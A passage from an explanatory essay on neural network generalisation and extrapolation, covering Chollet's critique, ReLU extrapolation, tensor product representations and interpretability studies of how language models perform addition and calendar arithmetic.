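Marcus's argument depends on how his networks encoded their inputs. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, made a more general argument in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He compares a network's layers to the movements of someone uncrumpling a ball of paper. Each movement is simple and smooth, and together they can untangle a complicated shape. Training requires the whole process to be differentiable, and therefore continuous, so a network is "a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations mapping one vector space into another". It can learn a task only if there is a learnable continuous map from inputs to outputs and the training data sample that map densely.

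Chollet calls the result local generalisation because the map quickly stops making sense for inputs unlike the training data. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon. People can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts, an ability he calls extreme generalisation.

He later said much the same. In a later edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the chapter *Future of AI* describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and calls such a curve a kind of database. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that large language models "work via memorization and interpolation".

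Some of the 2017 examples no longer hold. Chollet wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product manager's description of software into code, but language models now do this routinely. They have trained on enormous amounts of code, and they often write out intermediate steps and run programs, so their success does not refute the claim about distance from the data. But it suggests that people are poor at judging in advance which tasks lie near the data.

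A theorem by Pedro Domingos seems to support Chollet's view. As Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) explain in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, it shows that a trained network's output for an input x is approximately its output before training plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution depends on the network's errors on that example during training and on the example's similarity to x. Two inputs are similar in this sense if adjusting the weights to change the output for one also changes the output for the other.

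The theorem's measure of similarity need not fade with distance, so a network that combines training examples this way is not necessarily filling in from the nearest ones. In a network with a single weight w that computes wx, the similarity of two inputs is their product. A training example at 3 therefore has a similarity of 6 to the input 2 and of 300 to the input 100, and this network extrapolates perfectly. In their experiments, Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved simple tasks perfectly but ran into limits on a harder one, recovering a flat shape from its boundary. The theorem describes how training examples combine into an answer, but how far from those examples the answer stays correct depends on the similarity measure, and so on the network and the task.

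Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that networks almost never interpolate when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. They use the usual geometric definition, in which a network interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In one dimension, this is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. The number of training points needed to enclose a typical new one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If networks still do well on new images, interpolation in this sense can't be the reason.

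They are right about the geometry, as Marcus's experiment illustrates. Each ten-digit binary number is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others. A held-out even number is therefore outside the hull of the training examples, as any odd number is, but a network can learn to copy the even number and not the odd one.

For the same reason, the hull is a poor guide to distance along the manifold that the data occupy, which is what Chollet has in mind. If we remove 17 from the 100 points on the period-100 circle, it lies slightly outside the polygon formed by the other 99, so predicting its position counts as extrapolation. But it sits between 16 and 18 on the circle, and any smooth curve through its neighbours will pass very close to it. The objection of Balestriero and colleagues refutes the literal claim that networks interpolate. Chollet's claim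 survives in a vaguer form, because he needs to specify before any test how near a new point must be to the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Defenders of neural networks often cite universal approximation theorems. Roughly, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network matches the function to within that margin throughout the region. If the region runs from −1 to 1, the theorems don't guarantee that the network is accurate at x = 10. Marcus adds that they show what some network can represent, not that a network of a given size will learn it from examples.

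For the most common type of network, we can say what does happen outside the region. Its units apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With one input and one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = c + a₁ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₖ · max(0, wₖx + bₖ).

Each term is flat on one side of a kink and slopes in a straight line on the other. The network approximates a curve by spreading these kinks along the curve. To the right of the last kink, every term is straight, so their sum is straight too.

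Suppose a network of this kind has learned x² from examples between −1 and 1, and beyond x = 1 it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. Its output there is 1 + 2(x − 1) = 2x − 1.

| x | Correct value x² | Straight continuation 2x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 199 |

More training examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there and change almost nothing in the lower rows.

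*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks don't keep following a curve outside the training data, although in principle their last kink could lie far beyond it. The paper proved that the slope of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant along any straight line away from the origin, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, square roots and cosines. With suitable settings they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is straight in every direction from it.

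Neural networks are especially bad at extrapolating periodic functions, which matters for arithmetic because remainders and last digits are periodic. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that networks with the standard activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs) do not continue periodic patterns beyond the training data. A ReLU network continues them as a straight line, and a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, continues them as a constant. So if such a network receives n as a single value and learns from numbers up to 1,000 whether n is odd or even, its answers will stop alternating somewhere past 1,000.

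Ziyin and colleagues propose a remedy, the activation function x + sin²(x), which keeps oscillating as x grows. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the function they are learning. Networks with cosine units extrapolated cosines, though they were tested only on functions of one or two variables because they are hard to train with more. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer versions did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

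The circles inside the modular-addition networks don't provide this kind of oscillation, because they are only stored positions for a fixed list of tokens.

### Missing cases in logic

Distance from the data means little in logic, where an input consists of a few values that are each true or false. But the training data can still lack some combinations of these values. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, writing logical functions as polynomials with −1 and +1 as the truth values. If true is −1 and false is +1, then "exactly one of p and q is true" (XOR) is the product pq, a polynomial of degree 2.

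Suppose q is false in every training example. Then q = +1, so pq and p give the same answers on all the training data. Abbe and colleagues show that several kinds of network, including some transformers, learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, at least approximately. The match is less exact at larger learning rates. The table shows what this rule implies for three simple functions when q is always false in training.

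| Function | Lowest-degree fit when q is false | Errors when q is true |
|---|---|---|
| p XOR q | p | every case |
| p AND q | always false | when p is true |
| p OR q | p | when p is false |

Marcus's result fits the same description. When the last digit is always 0 in the training data, both "copy the last digit" and "always answer 0" fit, but the second has a lower degree because it is a constant.

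A preference for low degree is a form of Occam's razor, and it gives the right answer whenever the unseen cases follow the simpler formula. If the truth of a statement depends on p alone, a network that ignores q will generalise perfectly to the missing half of the table. Some preference is also unavoidable, because the training data alone don't determine the missing cases. But in symbolic domains, the lowest-degree formula that fits a restricted set of examples may not be the rule that a logician or a schoolchild would infer from them.

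### Encodings that make the line correct

Continuing in a straight line beyond the training data is a fault only if the correct function is not linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network will learn a linear function correctly even far from its training data, if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. Addition is linear when the network receives the numbers as values, because a + b gives each a weight of 1. Multiplication is not linear, but it becomes so if the inputs and the answer are logarithms, since log(ab) = log a + log b.

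For exact arithmetic, this reply only partly works. Examples with positive numbers alone do not cover every direction, and Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the training data left directions out. The weights also have to be extremely accurate. If the network learns a slope of 1.0001 instead of 1, the answer is off by 0.01 at 100, which rounding removes, but by 100 at a million, which is too large for rounding to fix. An error of 0.0001 in a natural logarithm also puts a product near a million off by about 100. An error of 100 in a million is excellent extrapolation by most scientific standards, but the answer still scores 0 on exact match.

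An architecture can also handle the non-linear part of a task. The shortest route to a junction can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring junction to the length of the road from there, then picking the smallest total. If the architecture picks the smallest total, the trained part only has to add, which is linear. Xu and colleagues report that graph neural networks (which pass information along the links between connected points) could extrapolate on such tasks to graphs with new sizes and edge lengths when the architecture, inputs and training data suited the task.

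Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, instead built a symmetry of the task into their networks, which solved visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" by choosing D from seven squares. The squares in each problem differed in size, brightness or position. Such an analogy stays valid when all the values are multiplied by the same factor or shifted by the same amount, so absolute values are irrelevant. The networks trained on small, dim squares in the upper left of the image and were then tested on ever larger and brighter ones further down and to the right.

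Webb and colleagues normalised each feature across the four squares of a problem by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Sizes of 3, 5, 9 and 11, for example, have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 3.16, so they become −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Sizes of 30, 50, 90 and 110 give the same four numbers, and so do 103, 105, 109 and 111. A problem with sizes outside the training range can therefore become identical to one within it. The match is looser in the actual network, which normalises learned features of the images, because these need not change in exact proportion to size. Webb and colleagues still report considerably better extrapolation than with the other techniques they tried, including several standard forms of normalisation.

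This result is evidence against the claim that networks only fill in between examples, but the researchers had to know the symmetry beforehand and choose which items to normalise together. Normalisation would help less with written arithmetic, because it discards the absolute values. Doubling every number in 17 + 26 = 43 gives 34 + 52 = 86, which is still true, but it changes every digit and removes the carry. In a second task, where the network predicted the next image in a sequence, Webb and colleagues had to restore the discarded mean and standard deviation before the network could draw a square of the right size.

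### Reading one digit at a time

Several premises of these arguments are false for a network that reads a number as a string of digits. Marcus's network had separate weights for each place. A transformer uses the same embedding and the same output score for the digit 1 wherever it occurs, so what it learns about copying a 1 in one place can carry over to the others. Marcus considered a similar design, in which a small network moves along the number and copies one digit at a time. He agreed that it copies any number, and objected only that it is really a symbolic program.

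The straight-line argument also no longer applies, because it concerns inputs whose values grow beyond the training range, and a longer number only contains more of the same ten digits. Nor does the network need to continue a periodic function to find the last digit, since it can read that digit directly.

Chollet's demand for dense sampling also becomes easy to meet. To add one column, a network needs the two digits and the incoming carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Short sums can cover all of them, while no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A sum far outside the training range may therefore consist entirely of steps the network saw in training. With three-digit tokens, as in Llama 3.1, the number of cases per column rises to 1000 × 1000 × 2, or two million, so the strength of the argument depends on the tokeniser.

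Chollet grants part of this in *The future of deep learning*, a companion to his 2017 essay. He describes recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, as slightly less limited because they repeat geometric transformations inside a loop. He adds that human programmers supply the loop, and that the network still carries information between steps as a point in a continuous space.

Other premises of Marcus's argument still hold in a different form. Attention on its own takes little account of order, so designers usually add a code for each token's position to its embedding. If the network learns a separate code for every position and has seen only twenty positions in training, the code for the twenty-first is untrained, and Marcus's argument applies to positions instead of digits. The network also has to select the right digits from a longer string than any in training, and poor results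 on large numbers show that it often selects the wrong ones.

The problem of missing cases arises again with carrying. In 99999 + 1, the carry passes through five columns. In 999999 + 1 it passes through six, which never happens in the training data if the network is trained on numbers of up to five digits. The rule "keep passing the carry on for as long as necessary" fits that data, but so does a rule that stops after five columns. A network that applies the same step to every column will follow the first rule automatically. If a network instead works out each digit of the answer from a fixed number of columns to its right, it can follow the second rule and still pass every held-out test.

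## The case that the vectors contain a hidden symbol structure

To apply the same step to every column of a sum, a network must encode the digit in a column separately from the column's position. A third group of researchers thinks that trained networks do encode their inputs this way, in arithmetic and elsewhere, so that their vectors contain symbols attached to positions even though nobody designed them to. Such a network could in principle handle a familiar symbol in a position where it never occurred in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a symbol system could guarantee this ability.

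*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the vectors contain a hidden symbol structure. Paul Smolensky, a co-author, introduced the mathematical format behind this view in 1987 and published a longer account in 1990.

### Binding words to positions

Interpretability researchers often treat a representation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the input. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4). So does "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. The same happens with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, the question of how a network can link separate pieces of information, such as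 a word and its position.

A separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject", would tell the two sentences apart, but a network would need a huge number of them. Smolensky's tensor product representation builds each combination out of two reusable vectors, one for the symbol (the filler) and one for its position (the role). McCoy and colleagues use the formula

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

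where each f is a filler's vector and each r is the vector of its role. The matrix W and the fixed vector b fit the result into the network's own space. The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. For two-dimensional vectors, (p, q) ⊗ (s, t) is a table of four numbers with ps and pt in the first row and qs and qt in the second.

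Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. A semicolon separates the two rows of each table.

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) = [2, 2; 1, 1] | (1, 3) ⊗ (1, 1) = [1, 1; 3, 3] |
| Object | (1, 3) ⊗ (1, −1) = [1, −1; 3, −3] | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, −1) = [2, −2; 1, −1] |
| Sum | [3, 1; 4, −2] | [3, −1; 4, 2] |

The first column of both sums is 3 and 4, as in the plain sum of the words. The second column has opposite signs in the two sentences, so it records who is chasing whom.

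To read the subject back out, the network needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the object's, which here is (0.5, 0.5). Applying it to the two rows of [3, 1; 4, −2] gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 and 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), or "cats". The vector (0.5, −0.5) gives (1, 3), or "dogs". The result is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two such roles, so including the verb would require a third dimension. If there are more roles than dimensions, the symbols interfere with one another, though a network can often still read them accurately.

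W and b can hide this structure. For example, the first sum can be written as the list (3, 1, 4, −2). If W replaces the first number with the sum of the first two and the third with the sum of the last two, and b then adds 1 to every number, the result is (5, 2, 3, −1). No number in this new list corresponds to a word or a role, but subtracting 1 from each number and undoing the sums recovers the original list and therefore both words.

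### Replacing an encoder with a formula

Smolensky raised the possibility in 1990 that networks might learn such representations by themselves, but he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak. McCoy and colleagues look for them in today's networks with a method called DISCOVER. They start with a network trained on some task, such as reversing a list of letters. Its encoder turns the list into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector into the answer. The researchers choose a set of roles and fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output comes as close as possible to the encoder's. Then they replace the encoder with the formula, leave the decoder unchanged, and count how often the whole answer is still right on lists they did not use for the fit.

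The formula implies equations that an arbitrary encoder would not generally satisfy. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, replacing Q with V at the start of a list must always change the vector by the same amount. The vector for QMZ, minus the one for QS, plus the one for VS, must therefore equal the vector for VMZ.

The most successful roles were bidirectional, which means they count from both ends. In QMZC, the M is one place from the left end and two from the right. For ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, the decoder still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time when the formula used these roles. Roles that count only from the left did badly, as expected for reversal.

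McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four architectures and three tasks on lists of up to six letters: copying the list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. Roles based on each letter's neighbours always did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional ones, so the bidirectional roles' success can't be due to having more adjustable parameters. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, a formula that gave every letter the same role also did reasonably well. The networks apparently encode positions mainly when their task requires it.

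### From lists to language models

A language model has no single encoder vector, because every layer produces one vector per token. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the full stop after a sentence would store information about the whole sentence. They trained separate networks to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector in seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. These networks reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They typically reproduced more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of the more complicated sentences word for word.

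Vectors from the formula worked as well as the real ones for the simple sentences and about as well for the lists. For the complicated sentences they worked better. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the real vectors and 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's own encoding is a noisy version of the formula's. That is reasonable, since the reconstructing network had trained only on the real vectors. But word positions fitted best as roles, much better than grammatical roles did, so the vectors at the full stops seem to store word order more than grammar.

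Reconstruction shows only that the information is present. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-OSS-20b uses it in six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

| Domain | Task |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Logic | Pick the first conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code | Predict what a short Python function does to a list |
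| Language | Turn a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question |

The researchers replaced the vector of every input token that varied between prompts, in all 25 layers, with one computed from a formula, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. The model normally gets 76% of the logic problems and 94% of the passives right, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. With the best formula, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. This formula assumes that each token also encodes all the tokens before it, and it uses roles that the researchers worked out for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object". This version of DISCOVER can confirm a guess about the roles but does not find them.

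### Editing one symbol at a time

If the whole representation is a sum of bound pairs, one can edit it by subtracting one pair and adding another. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. McCoy and colleagues also kept a word but changed its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then answer as if the economists had been polite. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, moving an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

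This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching because the researchers calculate each change from the formula instead of copying it from the model's response to another input. It also shows something about where the model keeps the information. Editing a word's own token was usually enough to change which word it was, but moving a word also required editing the vectors of many other tokens.

An edit might succeed just by moving a word from fifth place to eighth, whatever the word's grammatical role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that move a word between the same positions but between different grammatical roles, and applied each edit to the other's sentence. In most cases the wrong edit almost never worked. With relative clauses it worked more often, up to 61% of the time in the worst case, which suggests that the model's roles mix grammar with word order.

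### Pairs withheld from the formula

If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the tensor product formula can fit well even when the network uses an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter A in first position, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network encoded each pair separately, the refitted formula could do no better than assign the leftover symbols to the leftover positions at random. With n withheld pairs, the chance of getting them all right is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs and under 1% for five.

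McCoy and colleagues also added a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in the filler and role vectors. In the three models used to set the penalty's strength, it raised accuracy on the full stops with five withheld pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. For GPT-OSS with two withheld pairs, accuracy was 94% on the logic problems and 100% on the code and language tasks, but 43% in arithmetic, where chance is 50%. These figures come from the pairs used to tune the penalty, but in tests on further pairs, arithmetic was again the only one of the six tasks in which the formula did not clearly beat chance. They point out that noise could cause such a failure, but the evidence for reusable symbols is still weakest in arithmetic, the domain with the most exact rules.

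The pairs were missing only from the data used to fit the formula, and the network had seen them all in training. Predicting the missing pairs therefore shows that the network's code is regular, but not that the network would extend the code to pairs it had never seen. McCoy and colleagues make this distinction and acknowledge that networks often mishandle familiar words in new positions. They suggest that a network may build regular codes only for the combinations it has seen. Their example is word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. Taking its vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

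### A counter with blurred values

A program also has variables, whose values change as it runs. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a variable in small recurrent networks. The networks read between 1 and 20 tokens, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of response tokens and then stop. No token stood for a number. The quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 never occurred in training, but the networks reached more than 99% accuracy in an evaluation that included them.

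In one of these networks, the internal state moved a step along a line with each token the network read. At the signal it jumped sideways, and with each response it moved back along a parallel line. Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of the coordinates that would isolate the count, then copied just that part of the state from one run into another. If a network with three responses left receives a count of seven, it should produce seven more. The swap often worked, but less reliably for larger counts and for larger differences between the old and new counts. A computer program can change 3 to 17 as easily as 3 to 4, so Grant and colleagues call the networks' variables "graded" or "symbol-like". They add that small counts are more common in training, which may explain part of the effect.

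The count is both a point on a smooth line and something close to a variable, so one network can learn both shapes and symbols. Likewise, the filler vectors in a tensor product could lie on a circle or a helix. The shape would then encode each digit's value, and the binding would encode its position.

Two other results are less favourable. When the same token served for counting and responding, no rotation of one type of recurrent network's state revealed a clear count. Under a more flexible linear map, the state matched a program with one counter more than 95% of the time, but it also matched a program with two counters more than 95% of the time, so a good fit does not show which program a network follows. The W in DISCOVER is also a flexible linear map, and McCoy and colleagues accept that their method can't identify exactly which roles a network uses. In two-layer transformers, Grant and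 colleagues found no running count. Most of these networks recalculated from scratch at every step, in effect adding 1 for each token to be counted and subtracting 1 for each response.

### Whether training leads to algebra

None of this explains why training would produce such structure. Wang and Wang (2025) propose a theory in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*. Their main example is a family of tasks that includes modular addition. They describe a two-layer network by how strongly each unit responds to each frequency. The training error then depends only on certain averages, across all units, of three weights multiplied together. For each frequency, one of these products combines a unit's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The error is zero if the average of this product is 1 for every frequency and all the other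 averages are 0. The continuous training problem therefore has a solution that looks like a list of true-or-false settings.

They also prove that one can build further solutions by adding and multiplying existing ones. Their central theorem is that training moves each average towards its target independently of the others. In the example, the gap between the average and its target shrinks exponentially.

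The theorem assumes infinitely many units, infinitely small training steps and starting weights drawn at random from a bell curve. Every product must have an odd number of factors, and at least three. Finally, rotating or reflecting the weights must rotate or reflect their training updates in the same way. Wang and Wang say that ordinary networks do not meet this last condition by default, and call their results "an idealized foundation".

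A more serious difficulty is that the last two assumptions exclude each other. The symmetry condition covers reversing the sign of every weight, so this reversal must also reverse every update. But the updates from a product xyz are yz, xz and xy, which stay the same when x, y and z all change sign. The same holds for any product with an odd number of factors. An update that must both reverse and stay the same can only be zero, so the weights would never move. An appendix extends the theorem to other polynomials under a weaker symmetry condition, but the main version does not explain how a real network reaches its solution.

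The results about the solutions do not depend on these assumptions. They show that exact algebraic solutions exist among the continuous weights, which is consistent with the clean frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. However, the training error in the example is calculated over every possible sum, so the theory describes how a network could fit the whole table but does not cover sums left out of training.

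### Positions that never occurred in training

If a network binds symbols to roles, it can immediately represent a known word in a known role, because it has a vector for each. It has no vector for a role that never occurred in training, and the formula does not supply one.

The list networks are a clear example. A bidirectional role consists of a letter's distances from the two ends, and in a six-letter list these always add up to five. In a seven-letter list they add up to six, which never happened in training, so all seven roles are new and the fitted formula can't represent any of the letters. A missing role, like an untrained position code, would also cause errors in a network that binds digits to fixed places when a number is longer than any in training.

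Programmers avoid this by defining each place in terms of the one before. A network could do something similar if a single operation, such as a fixed rotation, turned the vector for each place into the vector for the next. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products allow roles of this kind, but their experiments use only fixed lists of separate roles. The experiments show that networks reuse symbols across the positions they were trained on, but leave open whether any network can generate the new positions it would need for longer numbers.

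The formula might also stop matching the model outside the inputs on which McCoy and colleagues tested it. Their arithmetic problems contain three whole numbers from −9 to 9, in one of two patterns, so only 13,718 expressions are possible. They fitted DISCOVER to 10,718 of these, and it succeeded on the others. That held-out test covers only a small range of one-digit numbers, so the inputs don't involve place value. McCoy and colleagues do not claim more than this. They say that they study how networks represent a problem, not how they compute the answer, and they describe networks as approaching symbol systems without fully becoming them, a position Smolensky calls limitivism.

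## Whether language models compute with the number shapes found inside them

McCoy and colleagues showed how a language model stores a short sum, which is only the first step towards calculating it. Other researchers have studied how pretrained models add. They agree that these models arrange small integers in orderly shapes, but disagree about which shape matters and whether the models compute with it.

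### A line, digits or a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The MLP layers mainly estimated the size of the answer, using Fourier features with long periods. The attention layers mainly worked out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even, using features with short periods. For 117 + 126, an estimate of about 240 leaves several candidates, and knowing that the last digit is 3 narrows them to 243. A model trained on the sums from scratch used only long-period features and was less accurate. Giving it a pretrained model's number embeddings restored its accuracy, so the short-period features seem to come from ordinary text rather than from training on sums.

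Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that these models add with the same clock method as the small modular-addition networks, combining the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b.

Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They first observed that models' wrong answers tend to contain a wrong digit, such as 243 instead of 143, rather than fall close to the right value. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, recovered values with linear probes and changed models' answers by adding vectors to their representations.

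These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A helix contains both a line and a period-10 circle, so a probe will find the line if it looks for a number's value and the circle if it looks for the last digit. Only interventions can show which of these shapes a model uses to compute.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues intervened in Llama 3.1 8B on questions that could be answered using either of two shapes. Asked for the month six months after August, the model uses ordinary addition to get 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although six steps around the circle of months would lead there directly. The researchers asked the model to count forward by up to two full cycles of months, weekdays or 24-hour times, and compared the results with sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

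The model's errors are already evidence against the idea that it computes with the circle. A circle has no end, so a turn that passes December should be no harder than one that stops before it. The table shows accuracy by the size of the sum before any conversion.

| Question | Sum within one cycle | Between one and two cycles | Between two and three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
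| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions, at most 16 out of 4,096, that each carry one quantity, to find where the model combines the month and the offset. Copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, such swaps worked 93.4% of the time for the month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after that MLP, success with the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. The MLP had evidently combined the two quantities. The circle of months was visible at the token for the month, but at the last token, where the answer forms, it did not reappear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

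Transplants between tasks showed that the MLP had computed a sum that was not yet wrapped round to fit the calendar or clock. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February, which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Transplants from sums into the three kinds of calendar and clock question gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model normally is. In the other direction, transplants into addition prompts produced different numbers for month questions with sums of 9 and 21, although both sums correspond to September.

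Transplants from month questions into addition questions gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Occasionally this "+100 echo" was stronger than the expected number. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place in these questions because the sums are always small.

The same test shows where the model goes wrong. It fails on "twenty months after October", but a transplant shows that it had correctly computed 10 + 20 = 30. When the model answered months questions wrongly, the transplant recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of these errors therefore come from converting the sum back to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

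The results for weekdays are less consistent. Transplants gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The inconsistency may arise because the model relies mainly on periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and 6, 16 and 26 fall at the same point on each of these circles.

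### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition depends on very few neurons. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output falls largely within the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the total. All but one of the neurons that met the same standard for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The next table gives the model's accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle, with either these 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP switched off.

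| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in the MLP off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Goodfire, some of whose researchers worked on the study, describes the mechanism as several small addition problems solved in parallel. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the answer should lie at 0 on the period-2 circle and at 2 on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 20. Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its circle, with a length that depends on the input. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the correct position.

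An MLP of this kind can multiply, which the clock method requires. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. In one period-5 neuron, one factor responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset has a remainder of 1 after division by five. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their factors in this way on the calendar and clock questions, but none do on plain addition.

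The smaller circles help the model distinguish the correct month from its neighbours, as their wide spacing would suggest. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, the model gave more weight to the months next to the correct one.

They also tested the circles separately from everything else in the vector. They trained probes to find the circles in addition prompts, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only after they multiplied the radius of the circles by ten, and it still largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete".

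Switching neurons off and transplanting values both gave good evidence that layer 18 adds, and that the same neurons add in all four tasks. Switching neurons off needs no amplification, and the transplanted values came from the model itself. The evidence that the circles alone carry the sum is weaker, because a tenfold enlargement moves the vector far from anything the model normally produces. Other directions may also carry part of the sum.

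### A collection of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have no general procedure for adding, and that a "bag of heuristics" accounts for most of their accuracy. The paper traces simple arithmetic to a small set of neurons. Each detects a pattern in the numbers, such as a number falling within a certain range, and favours the answers that go with it. For 17 + 26, a neuron that favours answers in the forties and another that favours answers ending in 3 would together single out 43.

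Much of this is compatible with the circles. Feucht and colleagues' period-5 neuron responds to one remainder of the hour and one remainder of the offset, so it is a narrow rule that covers one in 25 combinations. Their neuron for odd sums is also a rule, and it is half of the period-2 circle. A complete set of such rules could look like a circle when researchers plot their combined output. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, with its approximate clues, has the same form.

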